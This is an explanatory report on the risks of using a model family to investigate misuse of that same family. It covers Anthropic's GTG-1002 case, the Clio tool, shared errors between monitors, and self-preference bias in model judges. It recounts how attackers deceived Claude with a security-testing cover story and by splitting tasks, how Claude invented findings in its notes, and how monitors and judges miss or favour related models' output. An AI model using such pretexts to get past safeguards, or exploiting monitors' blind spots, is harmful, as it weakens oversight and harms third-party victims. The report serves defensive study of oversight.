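# Risks of using a model family to investigate misuse of that same family

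## How AI companies use their own models to investigate misuse

Companies that develop large language models investigate people who misuse them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. Staff review the stored record of what the person asked for and what the model did. These records can be enormous, so staff use language models to help read them, including models from the same family as the one that was misused. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training data, methods or safeguards, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. The abused model is the one the adversary used, and the investigating model is the one defenders use to read, translate, summarize or classify the record.

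Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a public example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

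The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. The company described its own methods only briefly, saying that its Threat Intelligence team "used Claude extensively" to analyze the data the investigation produced. The attackers had also used Claude to carry out most of the attack.

### The steps of an investigation and the contents of a log

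Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps of its misuse investigations in order. Staff detect suspicious activity through automated tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the actor was doing and how, and who the actor is if the evidence allows. The company bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its policies and its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless). It also shares the findings with governments, partners or the public when it judges this relevant.

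Investigators work from logs, the stored records of a user's exchanges with a model. A log includes prompts, answers, uploaded files and tool calls, which are the commands a model issues to other software. In an operation like GTG-1002, much of the log is machine-generated. During GTG-1002, Claude also kept structured notes for the attackers on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each intrusion, though it exaggerated or invented some of its findings.

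Some of the most telling evidence in that case could be gathered without reading any conversations. At the peak, Anthropic counted thousands of requests, arriving at several operations per second, a rate no person could sustain by typing. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that it was sifting stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person.

Other logs consist mostly of ordinary language, often in several languages. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes an influence operation whose members wrote prompts mainly in Chinese and had ChatGPT produce social media comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. The same accounts drafted what looked like an internal performance review of the operation, with timelines and account maintenance tasks. This document closely matched the behaviour OpenAI observed on social media. Logs contain many statements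 by adversaries about themselves, and investigators have to decide which to believe. One user wrote in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this.

The name on an account does not establish who is using it. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a group of extortionists who spent roughly three weeks attacking further organizations with a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software call a model. Their activity would have appeared under a victim's credentials.

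A log may also cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In a public conversation, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Ben Nimmo, principal investigator at OpenAI, described an influence operation that went silent for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed with text from another source. He said that Anthropic reported months later that it had caught the same operation on Claude.

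Attribution in these investigations requires considerable judgement. Nimmo described a pro-Russian operation that also used ChatGPT to write promotional material for small Russian companies and unlicensed online gambling. This would be odd work for a government agency, and Nimmo thought a public relations firm with several clients was more likely to be responsible.

In the published accounts, models read conversations in bulk, score them for harmfulness, summarize them, and describe groups of similar ones. When a model summarizes a Chinese conversation in English, it is also translating. People review the flagged material and decide on bans.

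### Clio, stage by stage

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail an Anthropic tool that uses Claude to find patterns across very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic uses it both to study how people use Claude and to search for abuse. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

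The process begins with a sample of conversations and a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives as examples "what task is the user working on?" and whether the assistant pushes back at any point. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, except for simple ones such as the number of messages, which an ordinary program handles. In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, read the conversations, with instructions to leave out private details.

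Next the system groups the answers to one of the open-ended questions. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k groups. Given points x₁, …, xₙ, it looks for k centres μ₁, …, μₖ that make the following sum small:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The algorithm assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. The number of groups, k, can be in the thousands for a large dataset. The paper shows that this stage uses a sentence-embedding method from outside Anthropic and standard statistics, although the announcement describes the whole process as powered entirely by Claude. The stage is still only partly independent of Claude, because the algorithm groups Claude's answers rather than the conversations themselves.

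The system then drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, because describing a very small group could identify someone. For each remaining group, a stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads a sample of the conversation summaries and writes a title and a short description, called the cluster summary. Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones. Finally, a model reads the cluster summaries and removes any that contain private information. Outside researchers have since tried to break this protection. Analysts who use the hierarchy read descriptions that Claude wrote from Claude's summaries of users' conversations with Claude.

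For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized employees may see these results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team read the underlying conversations. The company does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

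One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

Before the 2024 United States elections, the procedure began with an extra step in which Claude selected conversations related to American politics and voting. Clio then grouped these conversations into clusters. Staff reviewed the clusters, ran Clio again on the doubtful ones, read some conversations by hand and removed accounts where they found violations. Any relevant conversation that Claude missed in the first step would have been left out of all the later ones.

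Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, as its developers acknowledge. It is better suited to detecting spam networks than a lone, careful attacker.

### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI describes its own use of AI only in general terms. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refers to "AI-powered investigative capabilities", and the June 2025 report calls AI "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams". In October 2025 the host of the conversation with Nimmo spoke of "a mix of OpenAI technology and traditional investigative methods". *Disrupting a new covert influence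 campaign from Russia* (2026) mentions building tools to detect and investigate such campaigns. These statements show that AI plays a part, but not whether a GPT model, a small classifier or some other tool reads the logs, or at which step.

Anthropic disclosed little more about GTG-1002. It did not name the version of Claude that its investigators used, publish their instructions to it, or state how much of its output a person checked. It may have had good reasons, since adversaries read these reports too. When Anthropic (2026) released data from three outside research projects that had used Insights, it withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. But without more detail, outsiders cannot measure how well a real investigation of this kind works. They have to reason from the published design of Clio and from experiments in which models do similar tasks.

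### Degrees of "same family"

Two models can be related more or less closely, and the risks differ accordingly.

| Degree | What the investigating model and the abused model share |
|---|---|
| Same model | The same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's behaviour |
| Sibling version | A product line and probably much of the training, but different weights |
| Same developer | Some training data and methods, across different sizes or generations |
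| Shared safeguards | The same classifiers, usage rules or guardrail, whatever the relation between the models themselves |

A guardrail is a safety layer that checks a model's input and output and can replace the answer with a refusal. It can affect an investigation even when the investigating model is much newer than the misused one, because a company may use the same guardrail for both.

In some uses of Clio, the model doing the analysis was the same as the model being analyzed, or closely related to it. In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Clio's cluster summaries, so it was either the same model or another version of it. In another analysis, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 500,000 conversations from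 that autumn for signs of harm.

In the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the investigating model may be more distantly related to the abused one. The abused models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in all but one case. That case involved the newer Fable and Mythos classes and concerned distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output. An investigator who used Claude Fable to read the logs from the other cases would be using a different model from the same developer. For GTG-1002, Anthropic disclosed only the name "Claude", so it is unknown how closely the investigating and abused models were related.

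### Why companies use their own models

The most obvious reason AI companies use their own models to investigate misuse is volume. Tamkin and colleagues note that users were already sending Claude millions of messages a day in 2024, far more than any team could read. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. A person who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 5,000 hours. Using a model also spares staff some repetitive and distressing work.

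Attackers have also become fast. In one extortion case, Anthropic found that the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigation that waits for a translator and a malware specialist may come too late to stop the theft. A language model can read many human languages and program code in the same log, and recognize when differently worded requests ask for the same thing. Several of the abuse networks found with Clio used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

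These are reasons to use a language model, but not specifically the company's own. The stronger reason for a company to use its own model is confidentiality. Logs contain users' private conversations, including those of innocent users, and sometimes data stolen from victims. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and used AI to organize stolen data. Sending such logs to a competitor's model would give that material to another company. Anthropic kept all raw conversations and computation on its own servers even when it worked with outside researchers, who received only the grouped results.

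A company can use an unrelated model to review its most sensitive logs without sending data elsewhere, because some developers publish their models' weights and the company can run such a model on its own machines. It would have to accept any shortfall in that model's ability and maintain a second system alongside its own. The in-house model is more convenient and, for many tasks, may also be the most capable one available.

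### Missed misuse and false accusation

An investigating model can make two kinds of error. It can miss misuse (a false negative), either by labeling a malicious record harmless or by failing to bring it to anyone's attention. It can also flag an innocent user (a false positive), which may lead to a false accusation.

When misuse goes undetected, the attacker can continue. GTG-1002 claimed to be doing defensive testing, and the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. The extortionists with the stolen API key compromised a French retail chain and probed an identity platform, among other things, during their three weeks. The people harmed are mostly third parties who have no dealings with the AI company.

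A false accusation can cut an innocent person or business off from a tool they depend on. Because companies share intelligence with the authorities, it can also bring that user to the attention of the police or a security service. The users at risk are fairly predictable. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people asking programming questions about security and networking, job seekers asking for help with résumés full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics.

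Because misuse is rare, even an accurate model produces many false flags. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are malicious, and that a model catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Human review is therefore essential. A company can also set the model to flag fewer conversations, but it will then miss more of the malicious ones.

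People are more likely to notice when the model flags a harmless conversation than when it misses a malicious one. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation about paladins can see the mistake, and a banned customer can complain, but nobody reads a malicious log that the model has labelled harmless. Tamkin and colleagues found some misses of this kind by comparing the company's classifiers with harm scores from Claude. The classifiers often overlooked sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation of it. Because the comparison treated Claude's scores as correct, it could not reveal harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifiers had passed as harmless.

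## When two models miss the same thing

When two models accept the same wrong conclusion, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. In a misuse investigation, the wrong conclusion is usually that a malicious exchange was harmless. The abused model helps with a request, and the investigating model later reads the record and also finds nothing wrong, so nobody examines the exchange further.

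How often two models falsely agree depends on how often each one errs and on their error correlation, which is the degree to which they are wrong on the same items beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance. Two models that each miss one malicious exchange in ten could miss entirely different ones or exactly the same ones. Testing each model separately would give the same results in both cases.

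Models from one family share training data and methods, so they are likely to share mistakes. Several studies support this, but the effect is often small, and unrelated models also make many of the same mistakes.

### The formula for false agreement

For each exchange in a set of malicious exchanges, let X₁ equal 1 if the first model labels it harmless and 0 if it labels it harmful, and define X₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of X₁ and X₂ over the set are the two models' miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both models miss the exchange, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

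The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Because X₁ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. The same holds for X₂. Therefore:

ρ = (FA − p₁p₂) / [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))]

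Solving for FA gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The rest of the formula is the change in overlap due to correlation, which is zero when ρ is zero and negative when the models tend to miss different things.

The share of malicious exchanges that both models miss can't exceed the miss rate of the more accurate model. When one model misses 10% and the other misses 5%, both will miss 0.5% if their errors are independent. If the weaker model also misses everything the better one misses, both miss the same 5%, ten times as many. The weaker model then catches none of the better model's misses, instead of 90% of them, and adds nothing to the investigation.

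Researchers can calculate FA only if they know which exchanges are malicious, so they measure it on test questions with known answers. Investigators reading a new log do not have those answers.

### Shared errors within and across families

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J). The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one statement follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. The false-agreement rate was the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted as true.

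The researchers read each model's verdict from its answer and from its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They read the activations with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones. A mass-mean probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

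With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement hardly differed (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). With logistic probes, the correlation was again higher within families (0.42 against 0.35), but false agreement was slightly lower (8.4% against 8.9%). False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

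Two of the five families contained only one model each. Those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. Among the three families with several models, the correlation was still lower across families. False agreement fell by about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and did not change with logistic probes.

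*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a larger family effect in a different task, labelling products for online shops. Among 210 pairs of model-based judges, the average error correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same family and 0.34 for pairs from different families.

Among the most capable models, errors may no longer correlate more strongly within families than across them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a general dataset, the error correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, the average correlation was 0.32 among three Gemini models and 0.60 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Before testing smaller open-weight models, Hossain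 and colleagues also predicted that errors would correlate more strongly within families. The prediction held on one dataset and failed on another.

| Task | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True-or-false claims, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Product labelling | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Better of two answers, RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |
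| Better of two answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models with a simpler measure. They measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60% on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, they found that being from the same company raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points on Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it raised the rate by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 more.

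Accuracy was a stronger predictor. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models. They were careful to correct for chance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure is

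κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score that is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for models that always agree. The score counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave to each answer. They sorted the models into bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

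An unrelated model is less independent than it may seem if it is about as capable as the misused one. A much weaker model would make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the mistakes of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were also wrong far more often, with about 66% accuracy on RewardBench against 89% for the leading ones.

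Even using models with different designs may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and other work against set criteria. On the errors about which the decision models were most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts for Jev and 86.5% for the Decider. If the errors had been independent, about half of the verdicts would have matched.

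Some of these errors are debatable, since the human graders disagreed about most of the items Jev got confidently wrong. The finding still matters for companies that screen conversations with a cheap classifier and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this setup with the cheaper language models, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The classifier kept the cases it was confident about, and the language models would have repeated most of its mistakes on those cases.

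Some questions may be so hard that every model gets them wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined this with nine models from seven families and 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2).

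Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question. This disagreement explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, and at most about a third in a finer analysis of several datasets. So the models share mistakes on questions that people find fairly easy, and a human reviewer may notice what several models have missed.

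### Why accuracy can matter more than family

An investigating model can share fewer misses with the abused model by making different errors or fewer errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the product of the two models' error rates, p₁p₂, accounted for about half of all false agreement. Choosing a different family reduces that part only if the chosen model is also more accurate.

Suppose the abused model misses 10% of malicious exchanges. The company could investigate with an unrelated model that also misses 10%, with an error correlation of 0.26, or with a newer model from the same family that misses only 5%, with a correlation of 0.36. The formula gives a false-agreement rate of 3.3% for the unrelated model and 2.9% for the related one, so the related model is the better choice despite its more correlated errors. If the related model also missed 10%, its false-agreement rate would rise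 to 4.2%, and the unrelated model would be better. The two options are about equal when the related model misses 6.6%.

Gorbett and colleagues found real examples of this trade-off. On the dataset of simple facts, the two models with the least correlated errors both accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. On the questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose additional errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

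The same thing happened when the researchers read activations instead of answers. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement fell from 13.3% with answers to 9.1% with mass-mean probes. It fell because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated. This may be an advantage of using an in-house model, because a company can read its own model's activations but usually not a competitor's.

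Comparing more accurate models still misses many errors. Two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the better probe's errors, and the other probe made the rest too.

### Looking for contradictions

Investigators do not know the right answers in advance, so they cannot calculate the rate of false agreement from a new log. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without those answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

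For example, one claim might be that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other that it is larger. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The check finds these six contradictions without knowledge of arithmetic. In the other four, the models share no contradiction, so the check finds nothing.

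The hardest errors to find are shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can determine the number of shared flips from unlabelled answers alone, because swapping which claim is true would turn correct agreements into shared flips without changing any answer.

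The check's success rate varies widely. Models that tend to say yes contradict themselves often, which makes their errors easy to catch. After correction for this tendency, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims, the range was 5% to 77%. A model that answers consistently leaves fewer contradictions to find, even if it is often wrong.

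In an investigation, staff could ask each model whether a user had permission to test a computer network and, separately, whether the user lacked permission. A model that answers yes to both has made an error. But a model that accepts an attacker's false claim to be a security tester will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so two models that accept the same claim would both pass the check. The two questions also have to be exact opposites. If the user had permission to test one network but not another, a poorly worded pair could flag an error where there was none.

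### Do investigations concentrate on the hardest cases?

A refused request gives the attacker nothing, so the exchanges that matter most to investigators are those in which the model helped. Often it helped because it did not recognize the harm, and an investigating model with similar judgement would tend to miss the same exchanges. Its average accuracy on all malicious requests, including refused ones, would therefore overstate its accuracy on the serious cases.

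The formula shows how large this effect could be. Dividing FA by p₁ gives the share of the abused model's misses that the investigating model also misses. If both models have the same miss rate p, this simplifies to

p + ρ(1 − p)

Suppose each model misses 10% of 1,000 malicious exchanges. The abused model then fails to recognize 100 of them.

| Error correlation | Missed by the investigating model among the abused model's 100 misses | Missed among the other 900 |
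|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.26 (average across families) | 33 | 67 |
| 0.36 (average within a family) | 42 | 58 |

In every row the investigating model misses 100 exchanges in total, so an ordinary test would show a 90% catch rate. Among the exchanges that the abused model missed, it catches only about 67% if it comes from another family and about 58% if it comes from the same one. In this example, most of the extra misses (23 of 32) come from correlation that exists even between unrelated models. The shared family adds the other 9.

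The 10% miss rate is invented, and the correlations come from probes judging true-or-false claims. The correlations between models reading misuse logs could be lower or higher. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when a model judges another model's output than when it judges a fixed set of claims.

#### Evidence from harmful requests

The closest direct test is in Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). Karne gave 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and recorded which ones it answered. Karne then ran the same requests through seven safety monitors, which are programs that flag harmful requests. Each monitor was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, so that none could do well by flagging everything.

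Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. On the versions that Gemma answered most often, the four monitors that read only the text of a request caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 26% and 4%. The example with 1,000 exchanges implies ratios of about 1.4 across families and 1.6 within them, both within that range.

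None of these four monitors belongs to the Gemma family, so a shared family cannot explain their results. Karne traces the overlap to a weakness that Gemma and the monitors share. Changes in a request's wording influenced all of them, even when its purpose stayed the same. Combining monitors helped little, because 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

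The other three monitors worked from Gemma's own activations, and their errors overlapped more with Gemma's. Applying the formula to Karne's figures gives error correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for these three and roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the four text monitors. This fits the idea that a closer relation means more shared misses, but the two groups also differ in how they work and how they were built, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of family. All the monitors also judged single requests, while an investigating model can read much more.

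Models do not always fail on the same requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 led at least one model to give a harmful answer. Only one model did so for 159 of these, nearly a third, and at least two did for the other 350. Some overlap is expected, since some prompts are more dangerous than others.

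#### When compliance is not a misjudgement

A model may help with a harmful request even when it can recognize the harm. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful scenarios in two forms, one asking for an analysis of the harm and the other asking for help in causing it. In many cases, the same model clearly identified the harm in its analysis but gave substantial help when asked. This happened in 4% of cases about human trafficking and 79% of those about surveillance.

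*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a similar gap in assistants that process images as well as text. The models refused only 50.2% of the harmful requests they had understood to be harmful, and 24.4% of those they had not.

This weakens the case against using a related model. If the abused model could recognize the harm but helped anyway, a model from the same family may do well when its only task is to analyse the record. It is less clear how far this applies to current commercial models. When Bugaud repeated the experiment with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models gave harmful help in only 0.2% to 12.6% of cases on average, and these remaining failures may have other causes.

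Many requests are also dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic reports that the GTG-1002 attackers relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, including network scanners and password crackers. Professional testers use the same tools every day. A model that helps with a network scan may be following a reasonable policy, given the information available at the time. An investigating model would then need more information about the user, whether or not it came from the same family.

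#### What the investigating model can see

The investigating model often has information that the abused model lacked, because it can read the whole account. The separate instances of Claude that carried out the GTG-1002 attackers' small tasks did not see the larger plan. A scan, a password test and a database query look like a break-in when they are seen together and directed at a company that never asked for them. An investigating model that reads them in sequence should therefore have a lower miss rate, and its errors should be less correlated with the abused model's.

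This advantage depends on how the company sets up the investigation. Clio, for instance, starts by having Claude read each conversation separately, so at that stage the investigating model can have as little context as the abused model had. Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts or several companies' models. Some of what misled the abused model, such as the GTG-1002 operators' cover story, stays in the log.

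Many cases also begin with a signal that doesn't depend on a model's judgement of a conversation, such as an outside tip. In the GTG-1002 case, the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection. Investigators who start from such a signal already have reason to distrust the account, and they can tell the model so. If the model then misses a malicious exchange, the company may underestimate what the attacker did, but it will probably still ban the account. Shared errors are more dangerous when a model screens large numbers of conversations and its verdict alone determines which ones a person reads.

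## Whether a model is lenient towards its own family's output

An investigating model may also misjudge a log because a model from its own family wrote much of it. Suppose the abused model wrote a script that copies a company's password files. An investigating model with a self-preference rates the script more favourably than an equally harmful one from an unrelated model, because the style is familiar. A model with a self-attribution bias rates the script as safer when the conversation presents it as that model's own earlier work. Both biases differ from a blind spot shared by the two models, which would keep the investigating model from recognizing the script as theft even if a person had written it.

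Switching to an unrelated model may reduce self-preference, but a company can keep the same model and avoid much of the self-attribution bias by changing how it presents the log.

### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own output over text from other models or people. In its experiments on news summaries, models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. But a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it, so removing the model's name from a log might not remove the preference.

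A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to test for this and found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate. Harmful self-preference, in which a model favours its own worse answer, appeared mainly on questions the model had got wrong.

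Even this may have little to do with authorship, because a model that cannot answer a question may be guessing when it compares two answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judging model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty of this kind explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. In an investigation, most of the errors on difficult exchanges would probably occur regardless of which model wrote the log.

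### Preference for related models

The investigating model is often another member of the misused model's family, so a preference for its family's output matters more here than a preference for its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) asked models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to choose the better of two answers, neither of which the judging model had written.

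The obvious measure would be how much more often a Qwen model chooses Qwen's answers than other answers. But Qwen wrote the best answers in this test, so an unbiased judge would also have chosen them more often. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other families j

Here P(j, f) is the average support, from 0 to 1, that judges from family j gave to answers from family f. Yi's answers received average support of 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Across all four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

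Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from related models was about twice as predictable to the judges, token by token, as text from unrelated ones. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, although this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect. Shared errors may also contribute. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 other models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own.

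*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to control for answer quality. Three people rated each of 5,364 answers, and nine models rated the same answers. Claude and GPT models scored answers from their own family higher than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral models did not. Many of the effects were small.

The preference persists in recent models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) had eight models, two from each of four families, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. Judges from an answer's own family, including the model that wrote it, ranked it an average of 1.27 places higher than judges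 from other families did. Together, these averages imply that models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and answers from the other model in their family about 1.2 places higher. Ansari and colleagues caution that they would need more models per family to separate the two preferences properly.

These experiments mostly measure the quality of answers, and a model that prefers well-written code won't necessarily judge a break-in harmless. Passing work that has failed is more like missing misuse. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs met criteria that a computer could check. They divided the rate at which each model wrongly passed failures from its own family by its rate for unrelated models. On a programming benchmark, the ratio was 1.62 for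 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.91 for GPT-5.

The GPT-5 ratio needs some care because it is based on a small number of errors. GPT-5's only relative in the experiment was gpt-oss-120b, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. A capable model's failures may also be harder to spot. On a test of simple writing instructions, the family ratios ranged only from 1.03 to 1.50. On medical conversations, both Claude models were slightly harsher on each other than on unrelated models.

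Detailed criteria may reduce self-preference in some tasks. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of it when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers against a detailed marking scheme. Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. The experiment included only one model from each family, so it could not test whether models favour their siblings.

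### Self-attribution bias

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

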